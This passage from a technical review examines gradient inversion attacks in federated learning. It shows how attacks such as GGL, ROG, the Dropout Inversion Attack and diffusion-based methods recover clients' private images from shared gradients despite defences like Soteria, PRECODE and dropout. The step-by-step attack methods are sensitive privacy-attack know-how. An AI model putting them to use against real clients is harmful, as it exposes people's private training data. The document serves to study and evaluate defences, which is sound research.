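Reconstructions also got worse with training when the attack faced other defences. After 500 training steps, the informed attacker's PSNR against Gaussian noise fell from 21.86 to 17.94 dB. Balunović and colleagues also attacked Automatic Transformation Search (ATS), a defence that trains on heavily altered copies of the images. The reconstructions began to deteriorate after 10 training steps, and after 50 the attack no longer recovered the images reliably.

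*CENSOR* reports the same result with no defence. It tested five attacks on a client that trained on one image per round for five rounds. Some attacks recovered the image in roughly the first two rounds, and others recovered only fragments such as eyes or texture. One attack, GGL, produced sharp pictures throughout, but they were mostly generic examples of the right class, because GGL inferred the label and used a generative model to produce an image of that class.

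*Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) links the decline to the smaller gradients of models that have trained for longer. This explanation fits the noise experiments well, because noise of a fixed size hides a small gradient better than a large one. It is less convincing for attacks that use cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length.

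Training a network doesn't make it safe, since Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained one. The server receives updates in every round, so a defence that works only later in training doesn't protect the clients who took part in the first rounds. *CENSOR* therefore concentrates its defence on the first few epochs.

### Are the features still the "essential cause"?

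The attack reconstructs images without using the defended layer's features, which refutes Soteria's assumption that hiding the features in one layer is enough. It doesn't refute Sun and colleagues' broader claim that images leak through features, because the other fully connected layers of ConvBig still reveal theirs.

When the client defends the second layer, the server can still recover the first layer's 5,184 input features exactly, so the feature account would predict the attack's success. When the client defends the first layer, the remaining two fully connected layers have about two million gradient entries, but the server knows the weights and could compute all of these entries from the label and the 2,000 features entering the second layer. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so these features alone can't determine it.

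The rest of the information must have come from the convolutional gradients, which have 3,008 entries in ConvBig, or from the image prior. Total variation is a weak prior, which suggests that the convolutional gradients contributed. But photographs are smooth enough that 2,000 measurements and a preference for smoothness might give a good picture, so the result leaves two readings open:

- Images leak through the features of fully connected layers, and Soteria failed because it hid only one layer's features.
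- Images leak through the gradient as a whole, and the features are only the easiest part of it to use.

To separate them, an attacker would have to ignore the gradients of every fully connected layer, including the biases, and search for the image using only the convolutional gradients. The network should be untrained, to give the attacker the best chance, and the attack should use several starting points and a good image prior. Running the same attack on the whole gradient would show how well it works when nothing is missing. ConvBig is unsuitable because its convolutional gradients have fewer entries than the image has pixel values. The larger network from Sun and colleagues' tests, with about 2.4 million convolutional weights, would be a much fairer choice.

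If the attack succeeded, the second reading would be right. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the search could simply have been poor. *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* gives a reason to expect difficulty, since a convolutional layer's gradient doesn't generally determine its input uniquely. But that analysis recovers the input one layer at a time, while gradient matching uses all the layers together.

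The nearest published experiment is by Scheliga and colleagues, who attacked PRECODE, the defence that inserts a random step between layers. They placed it just before the final classification layer and ignored the gradients of the random step and everything after it. In a network made only of fully connected layers, the attack still recovered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, at 49.5 dB. In two networks whose remaining layers were convolutional, it mostly failed:

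| Network | No defence | PRECODE, affected layers left out |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 15.61 | 9.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 16.27 | 10.19 |

This is only weak evidence for the first reading. The errors that reach the convolutional layers still pass through the random step, so even the true image doesn't reproduce the client's gradient exactly. The attack also performed poorly on these networks even without a defence, so it could reveal little about what convolutional gradients contain.

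Experiments on text don't settle the question either. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested an attack that uses only some of the gradients of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Restricting the attacker to the gradients of one layer, or of one component of a layer, did not eliminate the leak. But the tested components are fully connected layers that the network applies to each word, so they reveal features in the same way as the layers that Soteria left unprotected.

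## Random features: PRECODE and dropout

Soteria changes only what the client reports about one layer, so an attacker can ignore that layer and match the rest of the gradient. A defence can instead alter the features that the rest of the network uses, which also changes the prediction, the loss and the errors passed back to earlier layers. PRECODE and dropout both do this with random numbers. Dropout is a common training technique that some researchers suggested might also protect privacy.

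### How PRECODE works

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021), in *PRECODE*, proposed a module that can go between any two layers of a network. By default it sits just before the final classification layer. It takes the features z that reach it and replaces them in four steps:

1. A fully connected layer, the encoder, turns z into k means μ and k standard deviations σ.
2. The client draws k random numbers ε from a standard Gaussian and computes b = μ + σε, entry by entry.
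3. A second fully connected layer, the decoder, turns b into ẑ, a list of the same length as z.
4. The rest of the network uses ẑ instead of z.

The client draws new values of ε in every training step and doesn't send them to the server. This design, called a variational bottleneck, comes from generative modelling.

The network could learn to make every σ almost zero, which would remove the randomness. To discourage this, the loss includes a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each entry of b, multiplied by a constant β. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The main tests used k = 256 and β = 0.001.

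Scheliga and colleagues expected PRECODE to protect images for two reasons. The first is that the attacker's copy of the network draws new random numbers at every step of the search, so the trial gradient changes even when the trial image stays the same. This reason is sound for ordinary gradient matching. They also argued that the gradient contains no direct information about the image because the loss depends on the random ẑ. That argument is wrong because the layers before the module still compute their gradients from features that aren't random.

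### The original tests

The first tests used two fully connected networks, with two and four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and the small convolutional network LeNet. The attack was Inverting Gradients on 128 single images, and it counted as successful on an image if the reconstruction's SSIM was at least 0.6. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with PRECODE | Attack success | Attack success with PRECODE |
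|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 53.1% | 51.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Four hidden layers | 54.9% | 54.2% | 100% | 0% |
| LeNet | 61.2% | 59.0% | 42% | 0% |

Gaussian noise did worse. On the network with four hidden layers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 also stopped every attack but reduced accuracy to 42.6%. With a standard deviation of 0.001, accuracy was 51.4% but 64% of the attacks succeeded.

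The comparison with gradient compression is less reliable. Zeroing the smallest 10% of gradient entries left the same network at 10.0% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. In a later test by the same group, a similar network reached 55.3% after clients zeroed 90% of the entries, so a fault in the training setup probably caused the first result.

PRECODE also kept SSIM below 0.15 on batches of 8 and 16 images and after 1 and 50 epochs of training. SSIM rose slightly during training, although it usually falls without a defence, possibly because the network learned to make σ smaller.

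Scheliga and colleagues tested only attacks that search for the image. They warned that analytical attacks might do better, but expected these to need a sophisticated way to account for the random sampling.

### Dividing the first layer's gradient

Balunović and colleagues found that an analytical attack can ignore PRECODE's sampling. They put the module before the last layer of a fully connected network with five layers of 500 neurons, and recovered CIFAR-10 images by dividing the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The PSNR was above 150 dB in every experiment, which for pixels between 0 and 1 means an MSE below 10⁻¹⁵. They used their own implementation of PRECODE, but this hardly matters because the attack doesn't use the module's gradients.

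The earlier example of a layer with input (2, 0, 1) shows why the attack works. Suppose a random draw later in the network changes the layer's output errors from 0.3 and −0.5 to 0.1 and −0.8. The rows of the weight gradient become (0.2, 0, 0.1) and (−1.6, 0, −0.8), and the bias gradient becomes (0.1, −0.8). Dividing either row by its entry in the bias gradient still gives (2, 0, 1), because each error appears in both gradients and cancels.

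In response, the paper whose PRECODE experiments appeared in the last section, now titled *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022), proposes removing the biases from all fully connected layers. With PRECODE on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy only from 59.8% to 59.7%.

Without the biases, the attacker still recovers the whole image except for its scale, so the image has the wrong brightness and may be a negative. The attacker could correct most of this by trying both signs and rescaling the pixels to a plausible range.

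### Which gradients become random

The gradient of a fully connected layer is δrᵀ, where δ is the error and r is the layer's input. PRECODE makes δ random in every such layer, because the error is computed from a random prediction. But it makes r random only in layers after the sampling step. The encoder comes before that step, so its input is not random.

*Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* tracked the trial gradients during an attack on a fully connected network. The gradients in the decoder and the final layer kept fluctuating from step to step. Layers with large gradients influence the search most, so these layers kept the trial image from improving, and the first layer's trial gradient never came to resemble the client's.

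The attack from the last section therefore leaves out the decoder and every later layer. The errors in the layers it still matches are random too, but the search can work anyway. In the first layer of a fully connected network, the cosine similarity between the client's gradient and the trial gradient is

cos(δ, δ′) · cos(x, x′)

where x′ is the trial image and δ′ its errors. A new random draw changes the first factor but not the second. As long as the two sets of errors point in roughly the same direction, moving x′ towards x increases the similarity. Even the true image doesn't bring it to 1, because the errors still differ, which fits the value of about 0.8 that the attack reached.

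On the fully connected network, this attack raised the SSIM from 0.01 to 1.00 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It took an average of 9,366 steps on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,869 without a defence, which is a modest amount of extra computation for an attacker who wants a particular image.

The attacker has to leave out all the affected layers. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*, tested this on a network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Defining success as an SSIM of at least 0.5, they found a success rate of 0% when the attacker left out only the decoder or only the classifier, and 85.9% when the attacker left out both, compared with 96.9% for the unprotected network.

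### What this says about convolutional gradients

The 85.9% result helps answer the last section's question of whether images leak only through the features of fully connected layers. The last convolutional layer of this network has 64 outputs. The attacker used the gradient of only one fully connected layer, the encoder, and for a single image that gradient reveals only those 64 features, which can't determine the 3,072 pixel values. Nearly all the information must have come from the convolutional gradients, which have 65,312 entries.

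This is strong evidence against Sun and colleagues' premise that convolutional gradients are not enough. Losing the later layers did make the reconstructions worse, lowering the average SSIM from 0.87 to 0.63.

The 2023 attack used a higher learning rate than the 2022 attacks on LeNet and ResNet-18, which mostly failed, and a different network.

### Adding noise to the layers PRECODE leaves exposed

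The 2022 paper proposes partial perturbation, which combines PRECODE with noise on the gradients of the layers before it. The table compares this with adding noise to the whole gradient of an ordinary fully connected network. It gives accuracy and SSIM on CIFAR-10. The attack is the adapted one wherever the client uses PRECODE.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise on everything: accuracy | SSIM | PRECODE with partial noise: accuracy | SSIM |
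|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 60.1% | 0.99 | 59.8% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 59.8% | 0.63 | 59.6% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.04 | 56.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 25.6% | 0.01 | 49.0% | 0.01 |

The paper treats an SSIM below 0.4 as sufficient protection. By this standard, combining PRECODE with noise requires only a tenth as much noise as using noise alone, and accuracy is about 4 percentage points higher. On MNIST, however, the combination still gave an SSIM of 0.47 at a noise level of 0.01. At 0.1, both methods protected the images with practically the same accuracy, about 98.4%, so adding PRECODE had no benefit. Zeroing small gradient entries instead of adding noise didn't protect the images with or without PRECODE.

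Combining PRECODE with noise did help a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On MNIST, the SSIM of the reconstructions was 0.84 with noise of 0.01 alone, 0.55 with PRECODE alone and 0.36 with both. The last score is barely below the threshold, and the test used only gradient matching. In a fully connected network, an attacker could also average the noisy copies of the image in the first layer's gradient.

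### Moving the random step earlier

PRECODE can also protect more layers when placed nearer the input. Scheliga and colleagues placed it after each of their network's three convolutional layers in turn, and attacked it by leaving out the decoder and all later layers.

| Position of PRECODE | Features entering it | Extra weights | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62.5% | 96.9% |
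| After the third convolution | 64 | 9% | 62.7% | 85.9% |
| After the second | 800 | 58% | 62.8% | 7.8% |
| After the first | 3,136 | 114% | 60.2% | 0.8% |

Placing PRECODE earlier in the network leaves the attacker fewer usable gradients. But it adds many weights, because PRECODE's fully connected layers need 3k weights for each incoming feature. These layers also discard the positions of features in the image.

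PRECODE's protection also depends on the size k of its bottleneck. With PRECODE after the first convolution, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.6% at k = 32 to 97.7% at k = 512. Scheliga and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which grows with k and whose gradient the attacker can still use.

For a single image, though, the encoder reveals its input z at least up to scale, whatever the value of k. Kariyappa and colleagues' feature inversion needs only z's direction. Here z is one convolution away from the pixels, where inversion is usually easiest. The low success rates at small k may therefore mean that gradient matching searches badly when few rows are available. An attack that recovers z first and then inverts it would test this, but the 2023 experiments didn't include one.

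### The convolutional variational bottleneck

The 2023 paper replaces the fully connected encoder and decoder with convolutions to avoid the extra weights. Two sets of filters compute a map of means and a map of standard deviations from the features. The client samples a value at every position, and a 1×1 convolution restores the original number of feature maps. The number of added weights no longer depends on the size of the image.

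Convolution also removes the encoder's most obvious weakness, because an attacker can no longer recover the features by dividing its gradient. Adding this module after the first convolution, with 5×5 filters and half as many bottleneck maps as incoming maps, made the small convolutional network 9.9% larger. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who leaves out the layers with random features.

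| Network | Attack success | With the module | Accuracy | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 96.9% | 0% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 0% | 63.4% | 63.5% |

Accuracy can rise because random features can stop a network from memorising its training data, as dropout does, and because the module adds weights. On four medical image collections, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +2.5 points.

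The settings need tuning. A very narrow bottleneck reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.6%, and a very wide one let 27% of attacks succeed. The best β for ResNet-18 was 2,000 times smaller than for the other two networks, and filters larger than 3×3 made training the transformer unstable.

A success rate of 0% means only that no reconstruction reached an SSIM of 0.5. Some information could still have leaked, and the average SSIM for the small network was 0.21. On simpler images the attack sometimes succeeded, including on 7.8% of the chest X-rays.

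The attacker in these tests leaves out the random layers but does not try to work out which random numbers the client drew. The same three researchers had already shown in their work on dropout why that matters.

### Dropout as a defence

Dropout sets each output of a layer to zero with probability p during training and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average size the same. It reduces overfitting because the network can't rely on any single feature. Each training step uses a new random mask of zeros and ones that determines which outputs are kept. Unlike Soteria's pruned features, the masked outputs go forward through the network.

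Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, tested how much dropout protects images. An attacker who uses Inverting Gradients can simply draw new dropout masks at every step or turn dropout off, but neither works well. New masks make the trial gradient change randomly between steps, as with PRECODE. Turning dropout off gives a stable trial gradient, but from a different network than the client used, so even the true image doesn't reproduce the client's gradient.

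They then gave the attacker the client's dropout masks. The table shows accuracy and SSIM on CIFAR-10 for a fully connected network and a small vision transformer.

| Network | p | Accuracy | SSIM, ordinary attack | SSIM, masks known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 54.7% | 1.00 | – |
| | 0.25 | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| | 0.5 | 38.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| | 0.75 | 27.1% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 64.5% | 0.87 | – |
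| | 0.25 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| | 0.5 | 67.0% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| | 0.75 | 45.1% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

For the transformer, dropout at p = 0.25 improves accuracy by 6 points and blocks the attack as long as the masks stay secret. An attacker who knows the masks gets better reconstructions than with no dropout. Scheliga and colleagues explain that the zeros in the client's gradient and the trial gradient then match automatically, which leaves fewer values to fit.

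### Estimating the masks

The Dropout Inversion Attack treats the masks as further unknowns and searches for them along with the image:

1. Start with a random trial image and random masks, drawn with the client's dropout rate. The server knows the rate and the positions of the dropout layers because they are part of the model.
2. Run the image through the network with these masks and compute the trial gradient.
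3. Adjust the image and the masks to bring the trial gradient closer to the client's.
4. Limit every mask entry to between 0 and 1, and repeat from step 2.

The masks found by the attack contain fractions, though the client's contain only zeros and ones. Rounding them during the search made the search unstable. The final version of the attack also penalises masks whose share of dropped outputs differs from the dropout rate p. This penalty helped most on transformers and larger batches.

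| Network and data | SSIM without dropout | p | Ordinary attack | Dropout Inversion Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

On LeNet and ResNet-18, the results were about the same at p = 0.25 and 0.75. These networks had dropout only before the last layer, so most of the gradient still came from layers with unmasked inputs.

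The attack becomes harder with batches, because every image has its own masks. For the small transformer, SSIM fell below 0.6 when p was at least 0.5 and the batch had four or more images. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, SSIM was still 0.63 at p = 0.75 with 16 images. The networks were untrained and the client took a single step, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

For one image in a fully connected network, the attacker may not need to search for the masks. A dropped feature, like one Soteria prunes, leaves a column of zeros in the next layer's weight gradient. The network in these tests used GELU, a smooth activation function whose outputs are almost never exactly zero, so the zero columns show which features the client dropped. This is harder in a transformer, because each patch has its own mask and the gradient sums the contributions of all the patches.

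Dropout can even help an analytical attacker. Scheliga and colleagues cite Enthoven and Al-Ars, who found that dropout after the first fully connected layer made it easier to recover images from larger batches. This is probably because fewer images activate each neuron, so more rows of the gradient come from a single image.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) applies the same idea to text. It adds mask estimation to an attack on BERT, a widely used language model, and alternates it with a search over word order. In one example with dropout active and a batch of two sentences, the attack recovered "mary is shorter than five feet" in full, while four earlier attacks returned jumbled fragments. All five attacks were given the labels and sentence lengths. The attacker doesn't need to know the dropout rate, because the common default of 0.1 is a reasonable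 first guess.

### Can an attacker estimate PRECODE's random numbers?

PRECODE's randomness has the same weakness in principle. A trial image and the network's weights determine μ and σ, so only ε is unknown. An attacker could search for ε together with the image, as the Dropout Inversion Attack does with masks, and then use every layer's gradients instead of discarding those after the sampling step.

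The number of unknowns doesn't rule this out. In the small convolutional network, the convolutional bottleneck draws 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 random numbers per image. The fully connected network in the dropout tests had 1,536 mask entries per image, and the attack estimated them well enough to recover the pictures. But the attack could use about 2.1 million gradient entries from that network, and the convolutional one has only about 72,000. The bottleneck's numbers may also be harder to estimate because they are Gaussian and can take any value, whereas mask entries are either 0 or 1.

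The 2023 paper doesn't report an attack on the convolutional bottleneck that accounts for the random layers, so its 0% success rates apply only to attackers who ignore them. Yue and colleagues also attacked PRECODE, using a learned image model.

In the December 2024 revision of *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion*, Scheliga and colleagues introduce attacks that imitate the client's random computation, and now conclude that no single defence they tested protects privacy well enough. Only a random module combined with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradient, reduced attack success from 100% to 0%.

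## Attacks that use learned image models to fill in what was removed

The attacks on Soteria and PRECODE in the last two sections mostly used total variation as their image prior, which only favours smooth images. A neural network trained on public photographs is a much stronger prior, because it can fill in textures such as fur, skin and foliage that a defence has removed from the gradient. But a realistic reconstruction may then come more from the network's training photographs than from the client's gradient, so it is harder to tell what it shows about the defence.

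### Searching a generator for the client's image

*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GGL, an attack built on a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image, and the other network learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. As they train, the generator's images become more realistic.

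GGL searches for the latent vector instead of the pixels. An ImageNet photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the latent vectors in these tests have 128. Let F(x) be the gradient of image x, T the change that the defence makes to a gradient, and y the gradient that the client sent. The attacker looks for

minimum over z of ‖y − T(F(G(z)))‖² + λR(z)

where R penalises latent vectors that would be unusual in the generator's training, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The attack has four steps:

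1. Read the label from the last layer's gradient, as in iDLG.
2. Estimate T from the gradient that the client sent.
3. Generate a trial image, compute its gradient and apply T.
4. Compare the result with y, change z and return to step 3.

Step 2 adapts the attack to Soteria, which zeroes the features with the highest scores and so leaves columns of zeros in the defended layer's weight gradient. GGL sets the same entries to zero in every trial gradient. In the earlier example, the features were (2, 0, 1) and Soteria pruned the third, so only the first column of the weight gradient was nonzero. After the attacker zeroes the second and third columns of the trial gradients, the true image's gradient matches the defended gradient exactly.

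This uses more of the gradient than leaving out the whole defended layer, because the attacker keeps every column that Soteria did not zero. It also avoids computing Soteria's scores for each trial image.

The mask is easy to read only for a single image. In a batch of 16 where each image loses a random 80% of its features, the chance that all 16 lose any given feature is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Nearly every column would then contain nonzero values, and the few zero columns would not show which features each image had lost. Real images probably have more pruned features in common, but the mask would still be incomplete.

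The search is also difficult, because gradient-based optimisers such as Adam have to work backwards through both the attacked network and the generator, and they can get stuck. Li and colleagues therefore also tried CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a group of latent vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. On small face images without a defence, Adam did slightly better, with a PSNR of 13.7 dB against 11.5. On ImageNet, Adam recovered nothing except the class, with an LPIPS of 0.80 against 0.57 for CMA-ES. They used CMA-ES in the tests against defences.

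### The test against Soteria

Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with random weights, using the gradient of one image and one local step. This is close to the easiest case for an attacker. Soteria pruned 80% of the features. The private images were celebrity faces from CelebA, reduced to 32×32 pixels and classified by gender, and ImageNet images at 224×224 pixels, with 1,000 classes.

The attack on faces used a generator trained on about 162,000 other CelebA photographs. The attack on ImageNet images used BigGAN, a public generator trained on ImageNet. The private images were not in the training data but came from the same collections, so the generators suited them well.

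The table shows the results against Soteria. GradInversion is another gradient-matching attack, which Li and colleagues ran without some batch statistics that it normally uses. They gave each of the earlier attacks four attempts and kept the one with the lowest gradient mismatch.

| Attack | Faces: PSNR | Faces: LPIPS | ImageNet: PSNR | ImageNet: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 4.4 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.92 |
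| iDLG | 4.9 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.92 |
| Inverting Gradients | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.87 |
| GradInversion | 5.0 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| GGL | 10.1 | 0.26 | 6.0 | 0.57 |

GGL's images are much closer to the originals by LPIPS, but their PSNR is very low. On ImageNet it is 6.0 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of 0.25, the largest error a plain mid-grey picture could have. For a photograph whose pixels typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, the grey picture would score about 12 dB, which is also higher than GGL's 10.1 dB on faces. The ImageNet reconstructions therefore look like photographs and share some content with the originals, but most of their pixels are wrong.

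The comparison also favours GGL for a reason unrelated to its generator, because GGL masked the gradient columns that Soteria had zeroed, while the earlier attacks tried to match the whole gradient, including those columns. An attack that combined the mask with total variation would show how much of the improvement came from the generator, but Li and colleagues did not report one.

Gradient clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so it has little effect on Inverting Gradients, which compares only the directions of gradients.

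| Clipped gradients | Faces: PSNR | Faces: LPIPS | ImageNet: PSNR | ImageNet: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | 12.7 | 0.30 | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| GGL | 11.2 | 0.17 | 6.5 | 0.56 |

When the gradient was usable, the attack without a generator came closer to the true pixel values, but GGL produced more natural-looking images. Which attack appears better therefore depends on whether the score measures pixel accuracy or natural appearance.

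Li and colleagues also varied the pruning rate for one face. At rates from 10% to 80%, GGL's PSNR ranged from 9.4 to 13.8 dB, while every earlier attack stayed between 4.3 and 5.1 dB. Sun and colleagues had found that attacks on CIFAR-10 could tolerate up to 40% pruning, but 10% was enough to stop the earlier attacks on this face. Li and colleagues suggest that a gender label reveals little about a particular face, so the features in a layer that predicts gender are coarse and easier to disrupt.

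They conclude that GGL recovers a person's profile regardless of the pruning rate. This is good evidence that heavier pruning doesn't stop the attack. However, pruning would also have little effect on an attack that took most of its content from the generator.

### Enhancing a small reconstruction

Yue and colleagues use a learned model differently. In their attack, Reconstruction from Obfuscated Gradients (ROG), gradient matching first finds a small, blurry image, and a trained network then sharpens it:

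1. Start with a random trial image and shrink it by a factor of four in each direction. For a colour image of 128×128 pixels, this reduces the number of unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072.
2. Enlarge the small image by ordinary interpolation, run it through the client's model and compute the gradient.
3. Adjust the small image to reduce the squared distance between this gradient and the client's, and repeat from step 2.
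4. Enlarge the final small image and pass it through the enhancement network.

To train the enhancement network, they shrank ImageNet photographs by several methods, added noise, and taught the network to undo the damage.

Yue and colleagues' test is considerably harder for the attacker than Li and colleagues'. The client trained on a batch of 16 ImageNet photographs of 128×128 pixels for five local epochs and sent only the change in its weights. The attacker knew the labels. Results were consistent across LeNet, a seven-layer version of VGG and ResNet-18. Yue and colleagues removed the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics of the batch.

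In this setting, Inverting Gradients failed even without a defence, while ROG's images looked similar to the originals. ROG improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2 and reduced the number of search steps from about 10,000 to about 100.

The attack needed both the small encoding and the enhancement network. Without the enhancement network, the images were blurry and distorted but showed some of the original structure. Without the small encoding, they were unrecognisable after 20,000 steps, and the enhancement network could not fix them. The network can therefore sharpen a layout that gradient matching has found, but it can't supply one.

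### Results against Soteria and PRECODE

Yue and colleagues then tested ROG against Soteria with 80% pruning and against PRECODE. The reconstructions kept most of the structure in the photographs under both defences, and the researchers describe them as close to the originals despite some artefacts. The evidence is mainly a set of example reconstructions from LeNet.

ROG needed no special adaptation for either defence. Against Soteria, the attacker reconstructed an image directly from the perturbed gradient and relied on the enhancement network to correct the errors. Against PRECODE, the attacker matched the gradients of the random module along with all the others.

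PRECODE is reportedly harder to bypass than Soteria. Scheliga and colleagues sometimes bypassed it by leaving out the layers with random inputs, but ROG suggests that even this may be unnecessary when the search has few unknowns and a strong prior.

A third defence, FedCDP, clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. ROG still recovered image structure when the noise was as strong as the clipped gradient.

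### How the attack changes the accuracy–privacy plot

Yue and colleagues plotted each defence by the accuracy of the trained model and the LPIPS of the attacker's reconstructions. A good defence falls in the upper right corner, where the model is accurate and the reconstructions are poor.

Against the Inverting Gradients attack, ordinary FedAvg with no defence already looked nearly ideal. Soteria, PRECODE and FedCDP also resist this attack, so a researcher who tested only against it could mistake all of them for nearly ideal defences. Under ROG, the same accuracy came with better reconstructions.

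The result for FedAvg matters most here, because if an attack fails on an undefended client, its failure on a defended client is no evidence for the defence. The defences are not useless, though, since reconstructions under FedCDP got steadily worse as the noise increased. At the strongest setting, with noise 100 times as powerful as the gradient, some structure was still visible, but the model had lost much of its accuracy.

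The two axes of the plot come from different data. Yue and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients that held uneven mixes of classes, ten of which trained in each of 100 rounds. They measured LPIPS on ImageNet photographs, and explain that they had already used ImageNet's training images for the enhancement network. So no point on the plot describes a single trained system, and small differences between defences mean little.

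### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time, and by repeating this many times it can turn pure noise into a realistic picture. Since 2024, several attacks have used diffusion models in place of GANs, but most of the tests use noisy gradients and so provide little evidence about Soteria.

*Mjölnir* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to remove noise from the gradient itself. The attacker builds a substitute network whose gradients have the same shape as the client's, computes its gradients on other images, and trains the diffusion model on them, with each gradient arranged as a square grid of numbers. The model then cleans the client's gradient, and an ordinary attack reconstructs the image from it. If the attacker can estimate the strength of the client's noise, the cleaning starts from the matching stage of the diffusion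 process.

The model was trained on gradients from pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits and photographs. At the strongest noise setting tested, the reconstructed digits reached 17.9 dB, compared with 14.7 dB for the best earlier attack. On CIFAR-100, both attacks reached about 18.2 dB, so the benefit depends on the data.

Liu and colleagues tested their attack only against Gaussian and Laplacian noise. In their introduction, they list layer representation perturbation, citing Soteria, among the defences that the attack makes nearly useless, but in their discussion of limitations they say that the attack is not effective against representation perturbation. The second statement is much more plausible, because Soteria sets entries to exactly zero instead of adding noise, and a model trained to remove noise can't be expected to restore them.

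*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the client's gradient to guide a diffusion model as it generates an image. At every denoising step, the attack estimates the finished image, computes that estimate's gradient, and adjusts the image to bring this gradient closer to the client's.

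They attacked single 256×256-pixel images. On faces, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 added to the gradients of a small convolutional network, their attack reached 15.0 dB, compared with 13.9 for GGL and 11.3 for Inverting Gradients.

The 15.0 dB figure is optimistic because Meng and colleagues report the score at its peak. With noisy gradients, the reconstruction improves at first and then gets worse as the attack starts to fit the noise. An attacker doesn't have the original image and so can't tell when the peak occurs. Meng and colleagues tested Gaussian and Laplacian noise but not representation perturbation.

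These attacks are often tested on single images. *GUIDE* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to denoise the output of existing attacks, criticises an earlier diffusion attack for this and calls a batch size of one unrealistic for practical federated learning.

### A generative model against PRECODE

Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, tested their attack against only one defence that perturbs representations, PRECODE, and not against Soteria. The attack uses a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model. Given an image, the model outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which the image should change to become more realistic. The velocity is small for an image that already looks like a photograph, so the attacker adds its squared length to the gradient-matching objective as a penalty.

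Clients trained a small convolutional network on five batches before sending their weights. The attack matched gradients at a point between the weights before and after this training. Baglin and colleagues trained the flow-matching model on ImageNet without class labels, and tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They describe the model's training data as unrelated to the clients' data. That description fits CIFAR-10, but Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

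The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions on CIFAR-10 early in training. SME is a gradient-matching attack without a generative model, and it also uses a point between the two sets of weights.

| Defence | GGL | SME | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.560 | 0.621 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.150 | 0.443 | 0.469 |
| Clipping | 0.164 | 0.421 | 0.492 |
| Zeroing the smallest 5% of entries | 0.148 | 0.512 | 0.554 |
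| PRECODE | 0.157 | 0.369 | 0.385 |

PRECODE hindered the two stronger attacks more than any other defence did. The flow-matching model raised SSIM by 0.06 without a defence but by only 0.016 against PRECODE, where it raised PSNR from 14.7 to 14.9 dB. Most of what this attack recovered against PRECODE therefore didn't depend on the learned image model.

In this test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered the model's accuracy from 70.3% to 59.8%, and doubling the standard deviation lowered it to 10%, which is chance level. PRECODE's SSIM of 0.385 is lower than the 0.469 under noise, but it still indicates some leakage, and the attack did not account for PRECODE's random numbers.

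### When the generator invents the detail

The scores in the GGL column hardly change from one defence to another. Most of the picture probably came from the label and the generator, which the defences left alone. If most of it had come from the gradient, a defence that damages the gradient should have damaged the reconstruction. Baglin and colleagues say that GGL's images match the class but are not faithful to the private photograph.

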